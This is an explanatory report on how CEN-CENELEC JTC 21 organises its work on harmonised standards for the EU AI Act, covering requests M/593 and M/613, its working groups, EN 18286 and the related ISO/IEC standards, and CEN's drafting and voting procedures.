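# How CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 organised its work on standards for the EU AI Act (request M/593)

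## What the Commission requested and how the committee is organised

CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes European standards for artificial intelligence. Its main task is to write the technical standards that support the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that sets binding rules for AI in the European Union. The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used for hiring, for border control or as a safety component of a product. Providers must, for instance, ensure that these systems are appropriately accurate and that humans can oversee them, but the Act gives little technical detail on how to do so. In May 2023 the European Commission requested standards to provide that detail, in a formal decision numbered M/593. The first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)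 announced.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

CEN is the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC is the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and committees of 34 countries. EU law recognises them alongside a third body, ETSI. CENELEC covers electrotechnical subjects, ETSI covers telecommunications and CEN covers the other sectors, according to *Standards Analysis ICT Sector Luxembourg* (2026), a survey by Luxembourg's standards institute, ILNAS.

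CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to support specific EU laws. Most European standards have no particular tie to legislation, and CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) puts the harmonised share at about a quarter. The practice goes back to 1985, when EU legislators began to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards. CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a training course for committee officers, describes the same division, in which the law sets mandatory goals and voluntary standards explain how to reach them.

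Harmonised standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them once the Commission has cited them in the Official Journal of the European Union. When CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission checks whether it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover and, if it does, publishes its reference in the Journal. Article 40 of the AI Act applies to the standard only after this publication. Article 40(1) requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system conforming to a cited standard meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 40*).

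In its published answers to common questions about AI standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof. A public authority can still challenge a system, but it must show that the system fails to comply with the law. A provider may also demonstrate compliance without using the standards, in which case the burden of proof stays with the provider.

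The standards are harder for some manufacturers to avoid. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for that product. Under a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manufacturer whose product counts as high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies either harmonised standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself.

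For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) of the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which apply to the systems themselves. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Article 17 is in Section 3, so Article 40(1), read literally, does not cover it. The Commission has nonetheless treated Article 17 as a provision for which a standard can give the presumption, and it cited EN 18286 in a decision that took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The July 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together, but only in describing future standards that would serve the AI Act and other product laws jointly.

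### The request of 2023 and its replacement

The Commission adopted M/593 on 22 May 2023 as Implementing Decision C(2023) 3215 and addressed it to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. European standards bodies may refuse such requests, but CEN and CENELEC accepted this one. iTeh's *M/593*, an entry in an online standards catalogue, links the request to resolution C058/2023 of CEN's Technical Board, which supervises CEN's committees. The AI Act was still a proposal at the time. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, so for more than a year the committee drafted standards while the legal text could still change.

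M/593 named ten subjects. The later request, M/613, kept them and tied each one to a provision of the final Act:

| Subject | Main provision of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | Article 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | Article 13 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 |
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) |
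| Robustness | Article 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | Article 17 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 |

For nine of the ten subjects on its list, the Commission asked for one or more harmonised standards, with supporting documents where necessary. For the tenth, conformity assessment, it accepted either harmonised standards or supporting documents. It also wanted the standards and documents to work together as one system. Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, is not listed separately, but CEN and CENELEC must cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management.

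Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the full text of M/613, gives more detail on what the standards must cover. Risk management must be a continuous process throughout a system's life, and risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. "Accuracy" means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, which is broader than statistical accuracy. The work on conformity assessment must serve both providers that check their own systems and those that use an outside body. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and criteria that someone else can verify objectively.

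Each harmonised standard must also include an Annex Z, a table that links its clauses to the legal requirements they cover and identifies any gaps in coverage. Providers can use the annex to apply the limit in Article 40, because it shows which requirements the presumption of conformity covers. If a definition in the standard differs from the one in the Act, Annex Z must state that the Act's definition prevails.

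M/613, adopted on 23 June 2025, is a new request that replaces M/593 and continues its work. Article 4 repeals the 2023 decision, and recital 6 explains that the Commission chose to repeal and replace it because of the extent of the changes and for clarity. Official bodies have described the relation between the two requests more loosely. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) refers to M/593 "and its Amendment M/613", and the Commission wrote of "an amended version" in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry into AI standard-setting in September 2025. M/613 would have ceased to apply if CEN and CENELEC had refused it, but by October 2025 they were counting it among the requests their work answered.

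The largest change was the legal basis, since the standards now had to match the Act as adopted instead of the 2021 proposal. The Commission also set a new deadline. Articles 1 and 3 of M/613 require the standards and the final report by 31 August 2025, but JTC 21 slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give August 2026, replacing an original deadline of April 2025. The year in the legal text is probably a misprint, since it would have left CEN and CENELEC only ten weeks from the adoption of the request. The Commission also asked for progress reports every three months instead of every six, and for access to an overall project plan. It required evidence that CEN and CENELEC had made their best efforts to meet the Act's objectives on standards, which include balanced representation of interests. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

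CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), a February presentation, predicted that the revised request would add sustainability and generative AI to the list of subjects, but the revised request, M/613, has the same ten subjects.

### Membership and working groups

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 on 1 June 2021, about six weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act and nearly two years before request M/593. The committee used a roadmap report from an earlier CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on AI to plan its first working groups and standards. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, provides the secretariat.

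The committee's remit is wider than the request. It writes European AI standards, considers international ones for adoption, and advises other CEN and CENELEC committees whose fields AI affects, such as those for railways and health informatics. CEN-CENELEC says the committee has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries, but its report of a July 2025 speech by the committee's chair gives a figure of over 1,000 experts from more than 25 countries. The larger number may include people who work only in national committees, but CEN-CENELEC has not explained the difference.

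Experts must apply to join JTC 21 through their national standards body, which usually runs a "mirror committee" to follow the European work. Luxembourg's mirror committee has 32 delegates, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, the national data protection authority, a law firm and the University of Luxembourg. ILNAS, the country's standards body, coordinates their work and represents Luxembourg in JTC 21. Other countries do the same, and each has one vote in committee decisions, however many experts it sends. A large company can place experts through several national bodies, but it has no vote of its own. European associations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment also take part, and a Task Group on Inclusiveness tries to widen participation.

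Five working groups draft the standards and coordinate the work. The names below come mainly from a chart in the Danish Standards presentation *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024).

| Group | Remit | Convenor | Name holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1, Strategic Advisory Group | Strategy and questions that cut across the other groups | Patrick Bezombes (France) | February and May 2024 |
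| WG 2, Operational Aspects | Practical implementation; home of the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | Emilia Tantar (Luxembourg) | May 2024 |
| WG 3, Engineering Aspects | Technical design and development | Probably James Davenport (UK) | May 2024, one source |
| WG 4, Foundational and Societal Aspects | Ethical and societal effects of AI | Probably Laurence Devillers (France) | May 2024, one source |
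| WG 5, Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems | Security needs specific to AI | Not known | – |

Some of these names are better supported than others. The February 2024 presentation confirms Bezombes, as does an undated entry in StandICT.eu's *CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence WG1 Strategic Advisory Group*. The evidence for Tantar in WG 2 is indirect but good. The Commission told the Ombudsman that Small Business Standards, the association for small firms, holds the convenorship, and Small Business Standards' *Digital society* lists Tantar as its expert in that group. The Danish chart is the only source here for Davenport and Devillers. It also places Francisco Medeiros in WG 1, Ansgar Koene in WG 2 and Anders Kofod-Petersen in WG 3, but doesn't give their roles. It marks WG 5 as new and names nobody in it. *Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems*,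 a page from the German standards body DIN, gives WG 5's title and remit but no convenor.

### What the leaders can decide

Sebastian Hallensleben of Germany chaired JTC 21 in 2024, with Bezombes as vice-chair and Kim Skov Hilding of Danish Standards as secretary. Hallensleben was still chair in July 2026, when he spoke at a conference in Shanghai (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). ILNAS also lists him as chair and Hilding as secretary that month. It lists no vice-chair or convenors, so Bezombes's two positions are certain only for 2024.

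None of these people can decide the content of a standard. The chair's job is to run meetings impartially and find consensus. CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) asks committee officers to make sure everyone is heard, including people working in a second language. A chair may step in when a participant misbehaves, but repeated misbehaviour goes to the national member that sent the person. Disputes go up through an appeals procedure.

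Convenors have even less discretion. Under CEN's rules, a working group drafts to the specifications and timetable set by its parent committee, which also decides when to disband it. The convenor controls the daily conduct of the drafting. With several hundred experts involved, this gives the convenor real influence, though the rules do not describe it as a power.

The committee as a whole can decide more. Since February 2026, joint committees led by CEN have been able to make three kinds of decision without consulting the Technical Board: withdrawing a document, removing a standard's link to legislation, and requesting a second final vote on a harmonised standard (CEN, 2026). The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC still decide on larger departures from procedure. In October 2025 the Boards decided that a small drafting group should finish six late drafts, and they asked JTC 21 to set it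 up.

### The AI Office in the working groups

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises how the Act is carried out, also follows JTC 21 through officials with the status of "European Counsellor". The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials held this status, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. They attend plenary, working group and task group meetings, explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts. They have no vote and, by the Commission's account, do not take part in drafting.

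The Commission monitors the drafting of standards partly for legal reasons. In the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice cited the Commission's detailed monitoring of standards bodies when it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. Monitoring also lets the Commission raise objections early, which avoids rejections later. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the AI Office, a related Commission unit and the Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft harmonised standards together. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

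The Commission's counsellors probably influence drafting more than their formal advisory role suggests, because the Commission also decides whether to cite the finished standard, and an uncited standard gives no presumption of conformity. If experts ignore the AI Office's advice that a clause falls short of the Act, they risk spending years on a text that the Commission will not cite.

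## Choosing between ISO/IEC standards and new European ones

JTC 21 can write its own standards, adopt those of SC 42, or develop new ones with SC 42. SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and JTC 21 had published 18, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité. JTC 21's total probably includes standards it adopted from SC 42.

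### The roadmap and the "architecture of standards"

Under CEN-CENELEC's business plan of March 2022, which predated the Commission's request, JTC 21 would mirror the work of ISO and IEC "whenever meaningfully possible" and avoid duplicating it. The committee would first look for international documents to adopt, and write its own standards where Europe had specific needs that no other body was addressing. Those needs could come from EU fundamental rights, the proposed AI Act and its timetable, or related laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

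The plan sorted future work into foundational standards, engineering standards and conformity assessment, with ethical and societal aspects relevant to all three. Engineering was the largest category and included accuracy, robustness, data and risk management. The framework guided proposals for working groups and standards but did not fix their titles or scopes.

After the request arrived, lack of time became a stronger reason to reuse existing work. A European standard usually takes three to five years. In February 2024, CEN-CENELEC presented ways for JTC 21 to finish in two years. The first was to adopt or adapt ISO/IEC standards. The committee could also draw on research and on other organisations, such as the engineering association IEEE and the web standards body W3C.

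The same presentation included an "architecture of standards" for answering the request. JTC 21 distinguishes between horizontal and vertical standards. Horizontal standards apply to AI systems in any sector and set the terms, requirements and methods for meeting the AI Act. Vertical standards build on these and add only what is specific to a particular sector or technology.

By September 2025 the architecture had five "foundational standards", which JTC 21 described in slides for the Council of the EU. Four each cover one subject of the request: risk management, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The fifth, the "AI trustworthiness framework", was to cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A separate standard covers datasets, the remaining subject, and JTC 21 is also writing standards on bias and computer vision.

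The programme is larger than this outline. JTC 21 had 37 standardisation activities in support of the Act in 2024, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Different working groups write the documents, so gaps and overlaps are likely. WG 1 therefore runs a "technical coherence forum", which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The forum compares the terms that different projects use and works through examples to see how provisions in one standard connect with those in another.

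WG 1 is also preparing a technical report for companies, CEN/CLC/TR 18347, which will explain key terms and how the harmonised standards relate to each other and to the Act. It will contain no requirements or guidance, and following it will give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. In December 2025 ETUC explained that it would show companies what structure and content to expect if the standards came late, which may be its main use. The report was still a draft in July 2026.

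### Three routes to a European standard

JTC 21 can adopt a published ISO/IEC standard, develop a new one in parallel with SC 42, or draft a "homegrown" standard within CEN-CENELEC. The routes differ in who controls the text and how many approvals a project needs before work starts.

To decide whether to adopt an ISO/IEC standard, the JTC 21 secretary opens an eight-week ballot, decided by simple majority. CEN's and CENELEC's Technical Boards normally approve every new project, but in 2023 they delegated decisions on ISO/IEC adoptions to the joint committees. CEN-CENELEC's procedure for joint committees, dated October 2024, sets out these steps. The additional powers that joint committees received in February 2026 do not affect the ballot. After a positive vote, CEN-CENELEC registers the project and submits the international text to its members for comment and voting. It can also adopt a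 text with European modifications, an option JTC 21 considered for ISO/IEC 42006, which covers bodies that certify AI management systems.

When ISO and IEC revise a standard that CEN and CENELEC have adopted, a parallel European revision starts automatically unless the committee asks the Technical Boards for an exemption. For example, a second amendment to the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 began in December 2025 under both JTC 21 and SC 42, according to DIN's project page *Information technology*. Parallel revision keeps the two versions aligned, but the European text then follows SC 42's decisions by default.

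**Parallel development** is used when the international standard does not exist yet. JTC 21 holds the same eight-week ballot and again needs no approval from the Technical Boards. SC 42 has led the parallel projects so far. European experts can contribute to the draft, and the members of both organisations vote on it at the same time. If both votes succeed, the same text becomes an international and a European standard.

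A proposal for a homegrown European standard must give target dates for a first working draft, a draft for public comment and a final draft. JTC 21 approves it by simple majority, either in an eight-week ballot or at a meeting announced in advance, and chooses CEN or CENELEC as the lead organisation. Both Technical Boards must agree before CEN-CENELEC registers the project. A JTC 21 working group writes the text, which gives Europeans control over its content but also means they have to do all the work.

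JTC 21 can also refer to an international standard without adopting it. It decided that it probably did not need to adopt ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring the accuracy of classification systems, because the trustworthiness framework could refer to it instead.

### How the committee chooses

In September 2024 JTC 21 took the unusual step of publishing its internal dashboard, as an annex to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The dashboard repeats the rule that work should build on international standards where possible, in order to "minimize divergence and speed up delivery". If standards diverge, a company that sells the same AI system in several regions may have to follow a different standard in each. Duplicate work also takes up the time of scarce experts. Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise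 was largely responsible for its delays.

When JTC 21 adopts an ISO/IEC standard, Europeans may already have helped write it. For example, Arnault Ioualalen of the French company Numalis edits SC 42's standards on the robustness of neural networks, and Rania Wazir of the Austrian company leiwand.ai edited the subcommittee's standard on transparency.

Speed is a weaker reason to choose ISO/IEC standards than it seems. Adopting an existing standard avoids the drafting stage, but a project run in parallel with ISO/IEC has to move at SC 42's pace. EN 18286, which JTC 21 developed itself, reached public Enquiry before ISO/IEC 24970, the parallel standard on logging, although JTC 21 had started on logging first.

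The strongest reasons for new European text come from the AI Act. A 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, sets out what harmonised standards would need. It gives its authors' views, not an official Commission position, but it is a good guide to what the Commission wants from a standard before citing it.

One criterion is whose risks the standard addresses. The Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals, while existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The two can conflict. For example, a hiring tool that unfairly rejects a small group of applicants might pose little risk to the employer's business but a serious risk to the applicants.

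The Centre also wanted standards to apply to AI systems and products from first design to monitoring after sale, whereas international standards more often deal with how an organisation is run. Requirements must be checkable, so a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. A long list of vague requirements would not help providers either. Finally, standards must keep up with current technology. The Centre found that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI, even though the harmonised standards must cover high-risk systems that contain general-purpose models.

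The existing international work met these criteria better on some subjects than others, and risk management was among the poorest fits. The ISO/IEC standard on risk management, which JTC 21 has adopted as EN ISO/IEC 23894, provides guidance that any organisation can adapt to its own context, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. The standard therefore has the wrong focus for the Act and contains no requirements that an assessor could check.

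The Joint Research Centre thought SC 42's list of the information AI providers should disclose could be a solid foundation for a transparency standard, if the final version covered risks to individuals and society. The ISO/IEC 27000 family already offered cybersecurity controls for the computer systems that AI runs on, but new text would have to deal with attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or designing inputs to mislead a model. ISO's general principles were a usable basis for conformity assessment.

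In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC. ETUC says the reason was "the specificities of the European context". These standards cover six of the ten subjects in the request, so the decision meant that most of the technical content would be developed at European level.

A project on "AI-enhanced nudging", the use of AI to steer people's choices, shows what joint work might have involved. JTC 21 had started the project alone and then agreed to develop it with SC 42. This required a new proposal without the European references, and the plan was to have one editor from Europe and one from India. JTC 21 could accept these changes because nudging was outside the Commission's request, but a risk management standard for the AI Act could not easily leave out European law. As a result of the decision, companies operating worldwide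 may have to work with two approaches to AI risk.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for Article 17

The best-documented choice concerns quality management. Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is a documented set of policies and procedures for complying with the Act. In December 2023, SC 42 published a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. In February 2024, JTC 21 was already preparing to adopt it.

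In May 2024 the AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final text of the Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by Adam Leon Smith, the editor of EN 18286. JTC 21 noted in its August dashboard that the Commission would not harmonise the standard. The committee then approved a separate project for Article 17, and that project became EN 18286.

*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) explains how ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 differ from the viewpoint of BSI, the British standards and certification body. An assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 examines whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while one under EN 18286 examines whether the provider's quality management system ensures that each AI system in a defined set complies with the Act throughout its life. A company could therefore satisfy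 ISO/IEC 42001 with a sound general process for testing its AI, but EN 18286 would also require evidence for each system, such as test results for a particular hiring tool.

The standards also start from different ideas of quality. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard and is not intended to define product quality. ISO's usual definition, from ISO 9000, is the degree to which something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In EN 18286, quality means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, an AI system that assesses job applicants cannot be of good quality if it violates their rights, even though they are not the provider's customers. Smith notes that the definition surprises people unfamiliar with quality management for regulated products.

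Naderi and colleagues also compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the individual elements of Article 17. The clause numbers below come from their slides, which they presented shortly before EN 18286 was available.

| Element of Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent | Clause 4.4 |
| Design and testing of each system | Requirements for general processes; optional controls | Clauses 8.3 and 8.4 |
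| Data management | Optional controls in Annex A.7 | Clause 8.5 |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Clause 9.4 |
| Reporting serious incidents | No equivalent | Clause 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities | No equivalent | Clause 7.3.3 |

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select controls from a list according to its own needs, which is a problem even where the standard covers the right subject. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not leave such decisions to the provider. If it did, a provider could follow the standard, omit a control that the Act makes necessary and still claim the presumption of conformity.

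ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful preparation for EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues found high overlap between the two on management responsibilities, planning, documentation, staff support and performance evaluation. BSI sells certification and training, so it has a commercial interest in both standards, but other evidence supports the finding. EN 18286 has annexes that map its structure to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. The Joint Research Centre had also suggested that a new standard could refer to the relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

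JTC 21 also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, although Belgium had voted against the project and the committee had questioned whether the adoption was still needed. The text went to Enquiry in November 2025, and iTeh Standards' *March 2026* (2026) lists it for sale as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Companies could easily misread the "EN" label, which marks a document as a European standard but does not show that the Commission has cited it. A company certified to EN ISO/IEC 42001 gets no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

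### The work items

The table shows the main standards that answer the request. It combines Portail Qualité's July 2026 list with the working groups and routes given in ETUC's newsletters. "Parallel" means SC 42 leads the drafting.

| Number | Subject | AI Act article | Group | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | WG 2 | Homegrown |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | WG 2 | Homegrown |
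| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness: logging | 12 | WG 4 | Homegrown |
| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness: transparency | 13 | WG 4 | Homegrown |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness: human oversight | 14 | WG 4 | Homegrown |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | WG 5 | Homegrown |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | WG 3 | Homegrown |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Mainly 10 | WG 3 | Homegrown |
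| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15(3) | WG 3 | Homegrown |
| prEN 18288 | Types of computer vision task | Supports 15(3) | WG 3 | Homegrown |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating the accuracy of language processing | 15(3) | WG 3 | Parallel |
| ISO/IEC 23281 | Types of language processing task | Supports 15(3) | WG 3 | Parallel |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12 | WG 3 | Parallel |
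| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | WG 2 | Homegrown |

The numbering of prEN 18229 has changed, so part numbers in older documents can be wrong. In December 2025, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. Naderi and colleagues still used that layout in July 2026, although JTC 21 had by then given logging, transparency and human oversight a part each. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) confirms the new title of Part 1, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) confirms that of Part 3. Portail Qualité lists no part for accuracy and robustness, but it lists only major standards, so JTC 21 may have moved these subjects to a further part. Their place in the programme is unclear. The standards on computer vision and language processing cover accuracy for only some kinds of AI.

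JTC 21 is using both an ISO/IEC standard and a new European one for logging. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information that AI systems record, and prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a division of labour in support of Article 12.

The Commission has cited EN 18286, and JTC 21 intends its own standards on risk management, trustworthiness, cybersecurity, datasets, bias and computer vision evaluation to become harmonised standards too. For conformity assessment, a supporting document would also satisfy the request. The plans for ISO/IEC 24970 and ISO/IEC 23282 are less clear. The two standards on types of task mainly give the evaluation standards a common vocabulary.

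JTC 21 has also adopted a number of finished ISO/IEC documents:

- EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023, on AI concepts and terminology
- EN ISO/IEC 23053:2023, a framework for systems that use machine learning
- EN ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on risk management
- EN ISO/IEC 8183, on the stages of data processing in an AI system's life
- EN ISO/IEC 25059, a model for describing the quality of AI systems
- EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, on AI management systems
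- CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24027:2023, a technical report on bias
- CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks

None of these adopted documents appears to be meant for citation. JTC 21 explicitly rules it out for ISO/IEC 42001 on its dashboard, and guidance and technical reports lack the requirements that a harmonised standard needs. On the same dashboard, JTC 21 classes the documents on terminology and machine learning as "supporting standards", a category it added to the ten subjects, and places EN ISO/IEC 25059 outside the request.

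Adopted standards can still affect compliance indirectly. The Joint Research Centre expected the core harmonised standards to refer to other documents, in some cases "normatively", which makes the referenced part a requirement. A provider that wants the presumption of conformity would then have to follow that part too.

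## Taking a draft from proposal to publication and citation

Under its normal schedule, CEN allows 119 weeks, or about two years and three months, to take a standard it develops itself from project approval to publication. The total is the sum of the stages in CEN-CENELEC's *Understanding the CEN Standardization process* (2026), a training course for committee officers. The committee has 68 of those weeks for drafting and revising, and the rest are for editing, translation and voting. The 119 weeks exclude the earlier ballot on the proposal and the Commission's later decision on citation.

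| Step | Who decides | Normal time before the reforms of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New work item | JTC 21's national members, by weighted vote | 8 weeks |
| Working drafts | Working group writes; the chair judges when a draft is ready | Part of the 68 weeks |
| Editing and translation | No decision | 13 weeks |
| Enquiry | National members of the lead body, by weighted vote | 12 weeks |
| Comment resolution | JTC 21 | Rest of the 68 weeks |
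| Editing and translation | No decision | 10 weeks |
| Formal Vote | National members of the lead body, by weighted vote | 8 weeks |
| Proofreading and publication | Technical Board notes the approval | 8 weeks |
| Assessment and citation | European Commission | Varies |

### From proposal to draft

The Commission's request limits what JTC 21 can propose in response. Its first annex lists every document the Commission wants, and CEN-CENELEC allows its committees to merge or split items only with a justification. JTC 21 has done both with the trustworthiness framework.

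JTC 21's national members now approve new work items themselves. Until February 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC both had to approve a homegrown project before it could start, and a CEN-CENELEC guidance page from October 2024 still describes that procedure. The Boards have since delegated the decision to joint committees. JTC 21's main projects on risk management and trustworthiness were already under way in 2024, so the change did not help them start sooner.

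A proposal for a new European standard needs a weighted vote in its favour and at least five national members willing to take part in the work. If the vote fails, the committee discusses what to do next. If the vote succeeds but fewer than five members volunteer, the secretary has four weeks to find more, and the committee can ask CEN's Technical Board to waive the rule.

Approval also starts a "standstill", during which national standards bodies may not publish new or revised national standards on the subject without the Technical Board's permission, with a few exceptions. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the standstill is meant to protect the European standard from competing national ones, which could otherwise appear during the years of drafting.

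Either CEN or CENELEC leads the work on each standard and runs the votes. The lead normally goes to the organisation whose member holds JTC 21's secretariat, but the committee can transfer a project to the other by simple majority. The choice matters because CEN and CENELEC count votes differently. CEN led the work on EN 18286.

The working group then writes the text. Its members take part as individual experts and do not cast national votes. The first working draft is due halfway through the time planned for producing the Enquiry draft. The group sends successive drafts to the committee, and the chair consults the secretary before deciding when one is ready for Enquiry.

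The committee decides by consensus, which in CEN and CENELEC does not require unanimity but does require that no important interest maintains its opposition on a key issue. If the chair doubts that there is consensus, the national members can settle the matter by majority, but the committee must record any remaining opposition.

### Enquiry and Formal Vote

During the Enquiry, national standards bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on whether it is acceptable as a future European standard without changes. Each country must consult all the mirror committees concerned and submit a single position. The Enquiry lasts 12 weeks, but before it opens, a member can ask for a four-week extension. Members may not formally discuss the draft at official meetings while the vote is open.

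JTC 21 must then decide how to respond to each comment. It can leave the work to a working group, but it remains responsible for the result and must formally approve it. If the group meets to go through the comments, it should make it as easy as possible for those who submitted them to attend, for instance by letting them join online.

If a draft fails the Enquiry vote, the committee can revise it and proceed to a Formal Vote, or hold a second Enquiry. The rules do not allow a third, so if the second shows that consensus is out of reach, the committee should abandon the project or consider publishing the text as another kind of document, such as a Technical Specification. Such a document would be little help to companies seeking a presumption of conformity, because EU law defines a harmonised standard as a type of European standard.

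If the Enquiry vote succeeds and the committee makes no technical changes, it can skip the Formal Vote and publish the standard. Harmonised standards also need a favourable report from an outside consultant. Technical changes normally require a Formal Vote, but the Technical Boards granted JTC 21 an exception in October 2025.

The Formal Vote lasts eight weeks and cannot be extended. Members can only accept or reject the text, without making approval conditional on a change, and those voting against must give reasons. After a successful vote, CEN corrects obvious editorial errors and keeps other comments for the next revision. In exceptional cases, the Technical Board can permit limited technical changes to avoid publishing a defective standard.

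If the Formal Vote fails, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC decide what to do, based on a recommendation from JTC 21. If it succeeds, national bodies normally have six months to adopt the text unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard.

### How CEN counts the votes

To pass in CEN, a European standard needs at least 55% of the votes, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions do not count. Countries with more than 35% of the voting countries' population can therefore block a standard, however few they are. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes, using a fixed weight for each country.

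When a standard answers a Commission request, CEN applies its voting thresholds twice, once to all members and once to "Blue-type" members only. Blue-type members are almost certainly the standards bodies of EU and European Economic Area (EEA) states, which would make them 29 of the 34 members. Clauses 6.4 and 6.5 of the CEN-CENELEC regulations set out this double count. The 2024 guidance page refers to clause 6.2, but that clause now excludes requested standards. For ordinary standards, CEN counts the Blue-type votes separately only if the proposal fails among all members.

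The double count reflects Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which amended the EU's law on standardisation. Under the amendment, only the national standards bodies of EU and EEA states can accept or refuse a Commission request, accept the work items needed to fulfil it, or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

The following example shows how the two counts can differ. All the votes and population figures are invented.

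| | All members | Blue-type members |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 19 | 17 |
| Votes against | 11 | 8 |
| Share of votes in favour | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Population of countries voting | 600 million | 430 million |
| Population of countries in favour | 360 million | 290 million |
| Share of population in favour | 60.0% | 67.4% |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Among all members, the draft easily wins enough votes but falls short of the 65% population threshold. It passes both tests among Blue-type members, so CEN adopts it. All Blue-type members must then implement the standard, including the eight that voted against. Of the other five members, the two that voted in favour must implement it and the three that voted against need not.

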